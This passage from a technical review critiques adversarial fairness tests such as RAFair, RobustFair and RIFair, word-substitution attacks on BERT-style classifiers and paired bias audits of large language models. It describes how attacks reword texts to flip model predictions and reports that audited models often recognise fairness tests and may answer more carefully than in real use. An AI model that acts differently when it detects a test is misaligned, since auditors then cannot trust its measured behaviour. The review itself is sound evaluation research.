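One reason is that APGD can use every feature to raise the individual's loss, while RAFair's sign rule is limited if the two people's gradients disagree on only a few features. APGD then often happens to leave at least one counterpart's prediction correct.

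The sensitive attributes may be another reason. *RobustFair* notes that the accuracy attacks perturb all input attributes. If APGD could change an applicant's age as well as their savings, it could use the model's dependence on age to make the prediction wrong. Copies of the applicant with other ages might still get the right prediction, which makes the case false biased. This explanation is an inference, and an auditor could test it by running APGD with the sensitive attributes fixed.

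APGD cannot replace the other two modes. Only 4.0% of its results were true biased, a smaller share than among the untouched seeds, because it keeps pushing the individual towards a wrong prediction.

The fairness column compares the attacks without using the true label. ADF left 58.2% of instances fair and APGD 59.3%. RAFair's false biased mode left 64.7%, and its other two modes left over 70%. Both older attacks therefore found more unequal treatment of any kind than any single RAFair mode did. RAFair's modes add control over who receives the wrong prediction.

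DICE had almost no effect. Its true fair share was 0.4 points above that of the seeds, a difference that could easily come from which 200 seeds were drawn. In its inventors' trial on Adult, however, DICE found far more discriminatory instances than ADF. Twenty steps of 0.01 probably suit DICE badly, and they may also suit ADF badly, since ADF normally moves by whole categories.

The gap between the two accuracy attacks is also suspicious, because ACG left accuracy at 79.1% and APGD at 43.4% though both maximise the same loss. RAFair's false fair mode lowered accuracy to 37.0%, even though it can change only some of the features that ACG and APGD can. An accuracy attack with the same limits and good settings should lower accuracy about as far or further. The accuracy attacks may have had tighter limits on how much they could change the inputs, or settings that did not suit these networks.

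### How the combined attack reaches 22.4%

RAFair's headline result is that the combined attack leaves 22.4% of instances accurate and fair, compared with 39.4% for APGD, 46.9% for ADF and 72.2% for DICE. However, the figures in the combined row are not consistent with each other in the way those in the other rows are.

Accuracy should equal true fair plus true biased, and fairness should equal true fair plus false fair. Apart from rounding, this holds in every row except the combined one. There, the classes add up to an accuracy of 58.6% and a fairness of 49.0%, but Li and colleagues report 32.7% and 42.4%.

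The row is most likely a worst-of-three count, though this is an inference from the numbers. In such a count, a person's prediction is robustly accurate only if none of the three modes makes it wrong, and robustly fair only if none makes it differ from a counterpart's. The scores for accuracy, for fairness and for both together could then be no higher than the lowest score under any single mode, and all three are lower. Pooling the results of the three modes would have left 51.5% both accurate and fair, so pooling cannot explain the row.

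A worst-of-three count also explains why the two false classes add up to less than the share of people with wrong predictions. One person can be true biased under one mode and false fair under another, but can appear in only one class in the table. On this reading, 67.3% of people received a wrong prediction at least once, while the two false classes hold only 41.4%, so the other 25.9% must be listed as true biased. The class shares in the combined row therefore depend on which failure takes precedence, so they are a poor guide to which kind of failure the model is most prone to.

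It also means that RAFair had three attempts at each person, while every rival had one. Comparing a single mode with each rival is fairer. The false fair attack alone leaves 27.7% accurate and fair, still 11.7 points below APGD, so most of the advantage remains. But that advantage depends on the doubtful settings for APGD and on the assumption that the old label still holds after 20 steps.

### RobustFair's counts

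In the RobustFair experiment, Li and colleagues ran ADF, EIDIG and RobustFair for ten global and ten local steps from each of 100 seeds. They ran PGD, APGD and ACG for 100 steps, and FGSM for one. They report that RobustFair found 2.2 to 7.8 times as many biased instances as the fairness tools, depending on the dataset.

These multiples compare numbers of records, and RobustFair generated far more records than the other methods, partly because it runs three modes. The arithmetic shows that the multiples compare RobustFair with the average of ADF and EIDIG, which is lowered by EIDIG's poor results here. The table compares RobustFair with ADF alone.

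| Dataset | ADF: biased / all records | ADF rate | RobustFair: biased / all records | RobustFair rate | RobustFair's count as a multiple of ADF's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,091 / 2,366 | 88.4% | 9,478 / 14,209 | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Bank Marketing | 3,653 / 4,494 | 81.3% | 4,746 / 10,001 | 47.5% | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 1,211 / 2,048 | 59.1% | 5,214 / 7,721 | 67.5% | 4.3 |
| German Credit | 909 / 1,048 | 86.7% | 4,760 / 6,303 | 75.5% | 5.2 |

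ADF does better by rate on three of the four datasets, and two differences between the searches help explain this. ADF's local phase starts from records that are already discriminatory, whereas RobustFair searches around every record from its global phase, whether or not that record failed. RobustFair's total also includes the output of its false fair mode, which doesn't target unequal predictions.

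The ranking also changes with the phase. When Li and colleagues ran only the global phase, the average rate was 50% for ADF and 39% for RobustFair. With only the local phase, it was 62% for ADF and 75% for RobustFair.

The published multiple for wrong predictions, 3.4 to 8.2, has a similar problem. It compares RobustFair with the average of four accuracy attacks, two of which generated hardly any records. PGD's total on Adult is 243 records, although 100 steps from each of 100 seeds could have produced 10,000, probably because PGD soon kept returning to the same few points and the total leaves out duplicates. RobustFair found 1.3 to 3.6 times as many wrong predictions as APGD alone. APGD had the higher rate of wrong predictions on Adult and German Credit, and RobustFair had the higher rate on the other two datasets.

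Li and colleagues' largest claim is that RobustFair found 4.8 to 15.9 times as many records that were wrong, biased or both as the other methods did. For this comparison, they counted only wrong predictions for the accuracy attacks and only biased ones for the fairness tools. Their breakdown by class allows a more even count. On average, RobustFair produced 7,726 records with some failure, 2.5 times as many as APGD's 3,079. To do so, it needed 1.8 times as many records as APGD.

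### Why counts vary so much

The datasets in Du and Chen's study allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records, too many for any tool to list every failure. Most tools can raise their count of failures by running longer. Even so, fairness testers usually try to maximise the count, and Du and Chen describe the goal of fairness testing as finding as many discriminatory instances as possible.

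Published counts for the same tool therefore differ widely. For gender on Adult, NeuronFair found 122,370 instances in the NeuronFair paper's evaluation, 21,600 in the DICE paper's 15-minute trial, and 12,791 in a one-hour test by Xiao and colleagues. Rankings also change. EIDIG slightly outperformed ADF on Adult in that one-hour test, with 12,503 instances against 11,540, but in the RobustFair experiment it found fewer than a quarter as many as ADF.

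A large count also makes the results look more precise than they are. RobustFair's 14,209 records on Adult come from 100 people, about 142 for each, and many differ from one another in a single feature. If one record fails, most of the others from the same person probably fail too. The standard error is therefore closer to that of 100 observations, which is up to about five percentage points.

Counts are more useful to a developer who wants extra training data, which Li and colleagues also generate these records to provide. Even then, 142 near-copies of one person's record are much less useful than records from 142 people.

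### The breakdown by class depends on the labels

Li and colleagues also sorted each tool's records into the four classes. The table gives the average number of records in each class per dataset, and that class's share of the tool's records.

| Tool | Source of the label | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | seed | 69 (74%) | 14 (15%) | 6 (6%) | 5 (5%) |
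| APGD | seed | 1,947 (39%) | 1,148 (23%) | 1,012 (20%) | 920 (18%) |
| ADF | vote of other models | 469 (19%) | 1,642 (65%) | 21 (1%) | 401 (16%) |
| EIDIG | vote of other models | 912 (67%) | 347 (25%) | 31 (2%) | 72 (5%) |
| RobustFair | inferred from the loss | 1,385 (15%) | 3,979 (44%) | 1,778 (20%) | 1,968 (22%) |

ADF found 1,642 true biased cases but only 21 false fair ones, partly because it searches only for unequal predictions. The labels probably lower the false fair count too, because the voting models tend to make the same mistakes as the network under test. When they agree with a wrong prediction, the record counts as true fair instead of false fair.

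The RAFair experiment supports this suspicion, because ADF's false fair share there was 11.2%, more than ten times as high. The search settings also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But given this result, it is unsafe to conclude from the 21 cases that ADF hardly ever finds false fair records.

The same caution applies to the split between true biased and false biased records. A vote that agrees with the model moves a record from false biased to true biased, but it doesn't change the total number of biased records. For ADF, that total, about 2,043 per dataset, is therefore more reliable than the separate counts.

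True biased is the largest failing class for every tool in the table. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks are most susceptible to true biased perturbations, followed by false biased and then false fair ones. The seeds may partly explain this pattern more simply. FGSM took only one step, and its shares are close to those of the untouched seeds in the RAFair experiment, where true biased was already the largest failing class at 16.5%. In that experiment, the false fair attack destroyed far more true fair predictions than the true biased attack did, which suggests the opposite order of susceptibility.

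Some of the 51-point fall in accuracy under the false fair attack may also be due to what Li and colleagues, in their later work on text, call "label mismatch", where changing the input also changes the correct answer. Neither experiment on tabular data includes an independent check of the labels, so we can't tell how much of the fall it explains.

### What a generated rate means for real applicants

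ADF's 88.4% on Adult does not mean that the network would treat 88% of applicants unequally. It is the share of failures among records that a search created while looking for failures. If seed s leads to nₛ records and a share rₛ of them fail, the reported rate is

rate = Σₛ nₛ rₛ / Σₛ nₛ

A seed with many records has more influence on the result, and tools such as ADF generate most of their records around seeds where they have already succeeded. Suppose 10 of 100 seeds are vulnerable, and the search generates 100 records around each of those 10 and 5 around each of the others. If 90 of the 100 records around each vulnerable seed fail and no other records do, the failure rate is 900 out of 1,450, or 62%, although only 10% of the seeds are vulnerable.

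On Bank Marketing, 81.3% of ADF's records and 47.5% of RobustFair's were biased for age. Xiao and colleagues tested a six-layer network on the same dataset and found that 27.9% of the real records and 25.8% of randomly generated ones were discriminatory for age. The networks were trained separately, so the comparison is rough, but the higher figures for ADF and RobustFair come mainly from where the tools searched.

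A rate per person is easier to interpret. If an attack finds a failure for 60% of applicants when each feature may move by 0.2, at least 60% have a failure within that distance. The true share may be higher, because a better attack might succeed where this one did not. Measured robust accuracy and robust fairness are therefore upper limits. At most 22.4% of these seeds could have remained accurate and fair under all allowed changes, provided the worst-of-three reading is right and the labels remain correct.

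Even a rate per person needs a correction for how the seeds were chosen. RobustFair samples evenly from clusters, so unusual people are overrepresented. If cluster c contains a share w꜀ of all applicants and a share p꜀ of its seeds fail, the estimated failure rate for the population is Σ w꜀ p꜀. For example, four clusters might contain 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the applicants and have failure rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Equal numbers of seeds from each cluster give a rate of 37.5%, but the weighted rate is 15.8%.

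The counterparts also have to be plausible. Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *TabChange* that changing only the sensitive attribute can undermine a fairness test by breaking that attribute's links to the others. Their tool measures mutual information, or how much knowing the sensitive attribute reveals about the other attributes. If the link is weak, the tool changes only the sensitive attribute. If it is strong, a neural network also adjusts the related attributes, while trying to keep everything else the same.

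Xiao and colleagues had found little cause for concern in their data, where average correlations between sensitive and other attributes were 0.05 to 0.10. But an average can be low even when two attributes are strongly linked, as gender and being a husband are on Adult. Adjusting the related attributes too makes it harder to isolate the effect of gender. If the female copy of an engineer also gets a different occupation and shorter hours, any of these changes could explain a different prediction.

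To estimate how often a model treats real applicants unequally, an auditor can run it on a representative sample of applicants and their plausible copies, without the attack. The auditor can then use the attack to find how small a change would cause a failure for those who pass, and plot the share of applicants with a known failure against the permitted change ε, starting with the ordinary failure rate at ε = 0. If the curve rises steeply near zero, the model treats many people correctly and equally only by a narrow margin, and a difference of a few hours' work or a little savings could be enough to cause a failure.

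## Attacking text classifiers without gradients

An auditor who doesn't own the model usually can't compute its gradients. With numerical data, the auditor can estimate them from the model's outputs. Gradients aren't enough for text, because a word can't change by 0.01 the way an income can, so the auditor has to replace words and watch how the outputs change.

Li and colleagues presented RIFair, an attack that replaces words, at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. Their paper is a rewritten version of the one that introduced RAFair. RIFair keeps RAFair's three targets but drops the sign rules and works on text instead of tables.

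### Estimating gradients from outputs

MAFT, the black-box version of EIDIG by Wang and colleagues, estimates each gradient component from the change in the output when one feature moves by h. The search did badly with the smallest values of h, probably because of rounding, although the estimation error should shrink in proportion to h. Neural networks commonly compute with about seven significant digits. If the derivative is 0.1 and h is 10⁻⁶, the output changes by 10⁻⁷, which is about the size of the rounding error.

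The average cosine similarity between the estimated and real gradients was above 0.8 on most datasets, and most individual values were close to 1. MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory instances than EIDIG and was 16% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. AEQUITAS, an older black-box tool, found about a fifteenth as many as MAFT. Hiding the gradients of a small network therefore does little to stop this kind of search.

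MAFT needs the model's probabilities. For a model that returns only a label, Wang and colleagues suggest treating the predicted label as having probability 1, which they call a coarse solution. The estimated gradient is then zero unless adding h to a single feature changes the label, so the search has no direction to follow until it is next to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues leave applying MAFT to text for future work.

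### Ranking words by deleting them

RIFair starts by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word x in turn, runs the model on what remains, and scores the word by the size of the change:

importance(x) = | f(v) − f(v without x) |

Suppose a classifier reads a biography and gives the occupation "nurse" a probability of 0.80. Without the word "ward" the probability is 0.50, and without "busy" it is 0.79. The importance of "ward" is 0.30 and that of "busy" is 0.01, so RIFair tries to replace "ward" first.

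This score shows that "ward" matters but, unlike a gradient, doesn't indicate which replacements would raise or lower the probability, so the attack has to try them one by one. The score can also miss words that carry overlapping information. If the biography mentions both a ward and a hospital, deleting only one may change little, even though replacing both would change the prediction.

RIFair ranks words using only the individual's text, so a word that matters for the counterpart but not for the individual ends up near the bottom of the list, even though it would be ideal for producing a true biased result.

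### One objective with three signs

RIFair replaces the separate objectives of the earlier attacks with a single one, which it minimises:

J = α · l(y, f(v)) + α′ · l(y, f(v′)) + β · gap(f(v), f(v′))

The first two terms are the losses for the individual and the counterpart, and the last is the difference between their predictions. A positive weight keeps a term small and a negative weight makes it grow, so the signs of the three weights determine which failure the attack searches for.

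| Target | RIFair's name for it | α (individual's loss) | α′ (counterpart's loss) | β (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True biased | robust biased | + | − | − |
| False biased | unrobust biased | − | + | − |
| False fair | unrobust fair | − | − | + |

The gap term adds little for the biased targets when there are only two labels, since one low loss and one high loss already imply a gap. It is more useful for the false fair target when there are many labels, because it favours giving both people the same wrong label.

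Unless β is large, one very large loss can still outweigh a correct prediction for the other person under the false fair objective, as it can in a plain sum of losses. RIFair checks the predictions before counting a pair as a success, so it doesn't count such a pair by mistake, but it may choose changes that mainly make one prediction extremely wrong.

### The search, word by word

After the ranking, RIFair goes down the list of words:

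1. Take the next word and look up its permitted replacements.
2. Put each replacement into the individual's text and, separately, into the counterpart's text, and run the model on all of them.
3. For each person, keep only the version with the highest confidence and the version with the lowest.
4. Compute J for the four possible pairs and take the pair with the lowest value.
5. Keep that pair if J has improved. Stop if the predictions show the target failure, and otherwise go on to the next word.

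With 15 replacements for a word, there are 225 possible pairs, and step 3 reduces them to four. With two labels, this shortcut still finds the pair with the lowest J for the biased targets, because J is lowest when the confidence for one person is as high as possible and the confidence for the other is as low as possible. For the false fair target, the shortcut is only approximate, because a version with confidence between these extremes could sometimes give a smaller gap and a lower J.

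The two people can get different replacements for the same word. Li and colleagues call this a decoupled search, and it accounts for much of what RIFair finds.

### Making the pairs and the replacements

RIFair creates a counterpart with a list of sensitive words. It replaces each listed word in the text with another value from the same category, so "he specializes in development economics" becomes "she specializes in development economics". Everything else stays the same, including clues that are not on the list, so a man's first name would stay in the text about "her". The pseudocode draws a new value for each sensitive word separately, so one person could be "she" in one sentence and "they" in the next unless the program links the choices.

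The replacements have to preserve the meaning of the text, or the true label may no longer apply. Li and colleagues take the 1,000 most frequent words in the texts and ask a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, for 10 to 20 strict synonyms of each. They then filter the suggestions with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. It compares the original sentence with the changed one in both directions:

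equivalence = p(original implies changed) · p(changed implies original)

A replacement passes if the product is at least 0.8, so each of the two probabilities must also be at least 0.8. Checking both directions matters for a change such as "China" to "Guangzhou", because working in Guangzhou implies working in China but not the reverse.

The usual alternative to the entailment filter is cosine similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Words on the same topic have similar embeddings whether or not they mean the same thing. With a threshold of 0.8, cosine similarity accepts "Guangzhou" as a substitute for "China" but rejects "Kampuchea" for "Cambodia", although both names refer to the same country. The entailment filter rejects the first substitution and accepts the second.

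Li and colleagues ran RIFair with each filter on records from Adult that Qwen2.5 had turned into sentences. With the cosine filter, the finished texts had an average equivalence score of 0.33, and predictions for 51% of the pairs remained both correct and equal. With the entailment filter, the score was 0.98 and the share was 69%. The stricter filter therefore eliminated more than a third of the failures. Many of the eliminated failures were probably cases in which the attack had changed what the right answer was.

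The score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the same type of model selected the replacements and scored the result. Li and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 grade the results, and it gave them 4.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for the cosine filter, but Qwen2.5 had suggested the replacements itself. They did not ask human readers to grade the results.

Entailment also doesn't guarantee that the text is normal English. In the published examples from Adult, a person is "28 years of age years old", her sex is "Lady" and her capital gain is "no capital gain manifestation". These phrases may well preserve the facts, but no real application would contain them, so a classifier that gets them wrong may not have a flaw that users would notice.

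### A bound on the gap between two people

RIFair attacks the text version of accurate fairness, which limits the error to a tolerance ε for every counterpart v′ and every permitted rewording δ. Li and colleagues prove that this also limits the gap between two similar people:

D(f(v ⊕ δ), f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ D(f(v ⊕ δ), y) + D(y, f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ 2ε

Here v ⊕ δ is the reworded text. If the individual's error is at most ε and the gap is at most K · d, then the counterpart's error is at most ε + K · d.

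The proof requires D to satisfy the triangle inequality, and cross-entropy does not. When the prediction is the probability of the true label, the limit can be lowered from 2ε to ε. If this probability is between 0.7 and 1 for both people, the two values differ by at most 0.3. The difference can reach 2ε only when one prediction can be too high and the other too low, as with predicted salaries.

The theorem compares two people under the same rewording δ, while RIFair may reword their texts differently. The 2ε limit still holds, because the definition limits the error on each reworded text separately. But when both the rewordings and the predictions differ, this proves only that the model makes a mistake on some reworded text, not that it would treat the two people differently if their texts were otherwise the same.

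### Results on four classifiers

Li and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, four language models that read a text and output a label. All are much smaller than the models behind current chatbots. They used data from Bias in Bios (biographies, from which the classifier predicts an occupation), Jigsaw (online comments that may be toxic), SST-2 (film reviews) and the Adult records written as sentences. Every attack could change only the 20 most important words in a text.

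Li and colleagues adapted ADF and MAFT, which aim only at unequal predictions, to text by replacing gradients with the effect of deleting words. Under each attack, 97% of the pairs kept equal predictions. TextFooler, a standard attack on accuracy that swaps important words for synonyms, left 71% of the predictions intact. RIFair left 59% of the pairs with predictions that were both correct and equal. That figure probably counts a pair only if all of RIFair's three objectives failed against it, since each objective alone left between 69% and 75%.

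The table gives the results for each objective as percentages, averaged over the four classifiers. The last three columns are calculated from the published values in the first three.

| Objective | Accurate | Fair | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True biased | 93.2 | 81.9 | 75.1 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| False fair | 71.3 | 93.9 | 69.3 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 4.1 |
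| False biased | 73.0 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 19.5 |

The results follow the same pattern as RAFair's on tabular data. Under the true biased objective, accuracy stays at 93% while fairness falls to 82%. Under the false fair objective, fairness stays at 94% while accuracy falls to 71%. Each objective also isolates its intended failure better than RAFair's modes did. For example, in almost all the unequal pairs under the true biased objective, the prediction for the individual is correct.

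Li and colleagues also report that RIFair uses 16.6 queries per attack and the adapted fairness attacks about 18.7. These counts can hardly be complete, because the ranking takes one query per word and every replacement takes another. With a limit of 20 words per text, the figures look more like the number of words each attack tried.

The best classifier depends on the measure. DistilBERT has the highest accuracy under attack, BERT has the highest fairness, and DeBERTa-v3 most often stays both right and equal, the measure on which DistilBERT comes last. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and fairness tests can mislead separately, but the gaps are tiny:

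- Accuracy under TextFooler ranges from 70.0% to 71.7%.
- Fairness under MAFT ranges from 97.1% to 97.7%.
- The share that stays both right and equal ranges from 57.4% to 60.5%.

If each result came from 1,000 pairs, a share of 70% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the range in accuracy. The two lowest-ranked classifiers on fairness also swap places when ADF replaces MAFT. DeBERTa-v3's lead could also come from the filter, which is a larger version of the same model. The replacements that the filter rates as equivalent may be the ones least likely to change DeBERTa-v3's predictions.

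### Bias or sensitivity to wording

The true biased objective split 18% of the pairs, while the adapted fairness attacks split fewer than 3%. Knowing the label may explain some of this difference, but being free to reword each person's text differently probably explains more. When Li and colleagues restricted RIFair to the same replacements for both people, true biased cases fell from 18.0% to 7.9% and false biased cases from 19.5% to 6.5%. False fair cases fell only from 24.7% to 22.0%, as expected, because a single rewording can make both predictions wrong.

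Li and colleagues conclude that applying the same rewording to both texts misses violations in which one person's text is fragile and the other's is not. But different rewordings can produce apparent violations in a model that has no bias. Suppose a classifier ignores gender completely and recognises a nurse if the biography says "ward" but not if it says "hospital unit". If a man's biography and its female copy are reworded identically, the classifier always gives them the same prediction. With different rewordings, RIFair can keep "ward" in his biography, write "hospital unit" in hers, and report a true biased case.

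One published example compares a Black woman's record in the Adult dataset with a copy in which her race is changed to American Indian. After the attack, her record gives her sex as "Female Gender" and her capital gain as "nil", while the copy has "Lady" and "no capital gain manifestation". The classifier predicts a low income for her and a high one for the copy. Race may have contributed to the different predictions, but so may the odd phrases.

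To separate the two explanations, the auditor can run the same attack, with the same word limit and replacements, on two identical copies of one person's text. No sensitive word differs, so any split must come from the wording. If the attack splits a share r₁ of the pairs that differ in gender and a share r₀ of the identical pairs, then r₁ − r₀ estimates how much the difference in gender raises the share of split pairs.

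Li and colleagues do not report this control, but their other results suggest that r₀ would be large. TextFooler changed 29% of the predictions by rewording alone. When the original prediction was right, the original and reworded texts already form a pair from the same person with one right and one wrong prediction. The control could therefore plausibly split as many pairs as the 18% that RIFair reports as true biased.

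The 7.9% from identical rewording is better evidence of bias, but it isn't conclusive either. Once an attack has pushed a text close to the classifier's decision boundary, any edit might change the prediction, including replacing "he" with "she" throughout. Changing a similar number of neutral words instead would control for this.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran a control of this kind on large language models, without an adversarial search. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter and swapped the gender words. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. Then they left gender alone and reworded one sentence per question, changing the same share of the text. The model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions, which is not significantly different. For a 70-billion-parameter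 model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

The control rewording must change about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues increased the reworded share of a text from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed on one question about medical care rose from 6% to 14%. Rewording too much text would therefore hide a real bias, and rewording too little would exaggerate it.

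With matched controls, several earlier findings of bias weakened. On a set of 100 medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of them concerned gender. On DiscrimEval, a test of high-stakes decisions such as loans, none of the 14 comparisons by gender, race or age remained significant, although Yang and colleagues used different models from the original study. These results don't prove that the models are unbiased, because the medical set is small and a control rewording that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect.

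Yang and colleagues also tested the method on the biographies of professors and nurses in Bias in Bios, one of the datasets in the RIFair experiments, and there it found bias. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But the models were usually so confident that this shift rarely changed the predicted label. For the larger of the two models, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more predictions than the rewording did. The shift would change the label much more often if an attack first pushed the text close to the decision boundary.

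### Paired tests of large language models

A chatbot's answer is free text and can differ between two runs of the same prompt, so a paired test can't require identical outputs. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar behaviour on the task instead of matching text. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure how similar the two answers are in meaning and fail the model if the similarity is below a threshold. On GPT, Llama and Mistral models, their tool detected up to 60% more fairness violations than an earlier testing method. As with the counts on tabular data, a higher count is better only if the violations are real, and the similarity threshold has to allow for ordinary variation between answers.

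Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, come closest to an attack in the style of ADF. Their genetic search looks for realistic questions that a model answers differently depending on the user's sex, race or religion. A language model writes the questions, the target model answers each version three times to reduce the effect of chance, and a judge model scores all the answers together. The search maximises

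fitness = bias · (1 − relevance/5) · (1 − acknowledgment/5) · (1 − refusal/2)

Bias, relevance and acknowledgment are scored from 1 to 5, and refusal from 0 to 1. The formula discounts a difference that is relevant to the question, that the model openly discusses, or that arises because the model refused to answer one of the users. A question with a bias score of 4, the lowest scores for relevance and acknowledgment, and no refusal has a fitness of 2.56, which is above the threshold of 1.8, so the search saves it. If the model discusses the bias at length and scores 4 for acknowledgment, the fitness drops to 0.64.

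Staab and colleagues ran the search against five models, removed unsuitable questions by hand, and tested nine other leading models of 2025 on the remaining 400 or so. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias, and Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B the most. More than 65% of the questions about sex got a biased answer from at least one model. In one example, a founder asked for an email proposing a fair split of a company's shares among three people. Grok 4 suggested 40% for the user if he was a man and an equal 33% if she was a woman.

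The 65% does not describe ordinary conversations, because the search selected these questions for provoking bias. The average score fell by about 40% when a typical first name replaced the explicit statement of sex, race or religion. The score does not measure whether an answer is correct, so equally bad advice for both users would count as no bias, just as ADF misses false fair predictions.

Other attacks keep the paired question unchanged and alter the text around it. *TrustLDM* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which can fill in a gap in the middle of a text. An attacking model writes the words before and after the gap, and is instructed to make the target predict a high income for a woman and a low one for a man. This sets the direction of the unequal treatment, as RIFair's signs do, but does not use the true answer. If the added words themselves suggest different answers for women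 and men, the result shows how easily the model follows suggestions, not what it would have predicted on its own.

*Lumos* (2025) avoids part of this problem by putting the same random prefix before both prompts. The prefix is built from pieces of a known jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Because both prompts have the same prefix, differences in prefix wording can't explain a difference between the answers, although chance still can.

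Wording also affects the size of the measured bias. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reworded questions from BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotypes. For questions about disability, swapping in synonyms lowered the bias score by 0.06, while changing prepositions raised it by 0.02.

It is also not always obvious that two answers should match. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders read answers to paired questions about the care of seriously ill patients. They judged that 91% of the pairs should get the same answer, so a difference could be justified in the other 9%. They found bias at an overall rate of 26%, but the rate varied significantly between graders.

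A developer can also run a paired test while the model is in use. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) compares Llama 3's answer about a person with its answers about otherwise identical people of a different race, and corrects answers that look unfair. When the model predicted reoffending, the method improved fairness between races by up to 27 percentage points.

The largest of the recent audits found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the name, which suggested the applicant's race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the average shortlisting rate was 56%, and the rates for Black and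 White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran included the kind of control that RIFair lacks. When four candidates had identical applications and names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equal. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender. Without any hint, the models also described the obvious paired tests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than it would in real use.

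Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger differences in hiring. When they added realistic details to the prompt, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or genders. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, all older than those in the 2026 audit, which used minimal prompts. The newer models may be fairer, or the short prompts may have failed to trigger a bias that would appear in real hiring. Testing the newer models on the realistic prompts would help decide between these explanations.

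## Attacks on fairness between groups

Group fairness compares averages over real people, such as the approval rates of men and women, instead of comparing each person with an altered copy of themselves, as individual fairness does. An attack on group fairness changes many people's records to make the difference between the averages as large as possible.

A model can be fair to individuals but unfair between groups. Rivas and Frank removed the sex field from the Adult data before training, so changing only a person's recorded sex never changes the prediction. Yet their logistic regression predicted a high income for men 19 percentage points more often than for women.

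### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Let ŷ be the model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable outcome, and let a be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. "Advantaged" here means only that the group gets more positive predictions on average. Three measures are common:

- Demographic parity requires P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0), the same share of positive predictions in both groups. The difference between the two shares is the parity gap.
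- Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In lending, these are the approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default.
- Equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate.

A violation of demographic parity is also called disparate impact, which lawyers usually measure as a ratio. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which the less favoured group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 0.8 times the other group's. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75, so the bank fails the four-fifths rule.

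The same bank could still satisfy equalized odds. Suppose it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whatever their gender. If two-thirds of the men and about 42% of the women would repay, the bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Demographic parity ignores the true labels, as does ADF's check on pairs, but equalized odds depends on them and is less reliable if they are biased.

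### From a gap to a gradient

Like a single predicted label, a rate of decisions has no useful gradient. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, therefore replace each decision with the model's probability f(x) of a positive outcome. Their relaxed losses are

L_DI = | mean of f(x) where a = 1 − mean of f(x) where a = 0 |

L_EOd = Σ_y | mean of f(x) where a = 0 and the label is y − mean of f(x) where a = 1 and the label is y |

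The first is the parity gap in probabilities. The second adds the gap among people with label 1 to the gap among people with label 0. To attack either one, Chai and Wang run PGD with the new loss L in place of the prediction error. Each step adds α · sign(∇ₓ L) to a record, then projects the record back into the allowed set.

Each person appears in only one of the two averages in L_DI. With N₁ people in the advantaged group and N₀ in the other, and with everybody else's contribution collected in a constant C, the loss is

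L_DI = f(x)/N₁ + C for a person in the advantaged group

L_DI = −f(x)/N₀ + C for a person in the disadvantaged group

To increase the loss, the attacker has to raise f(x) for everyone in the advantaged group and lower it for everyone else. The sign function discards the factors 1/N₁ and 1/N₀, so each person's step depends only on their group and on the gradient of f at their own record. (If the gap is exactly zero at the start, the attacker first has to choose which group to favour.)

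In the toy loan model, men are the advantaged group if the two groups have similar finances. A step of 0.2 in each money feature moves a score by 0.6, so a man at −0.50 rises to 0.10 and gets the loan, while a woman at 0.30 falls to −0.30 and loses it. For a linear model, the total effect on the parity gap is easy to calculate. If the largest permitted change moves a score by R, the gap grows by

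(share of men scoring between −R and 0) + (share of women scoring between 0 and R)

If these shares are 20% and 25%, the gap grows by 45 points.

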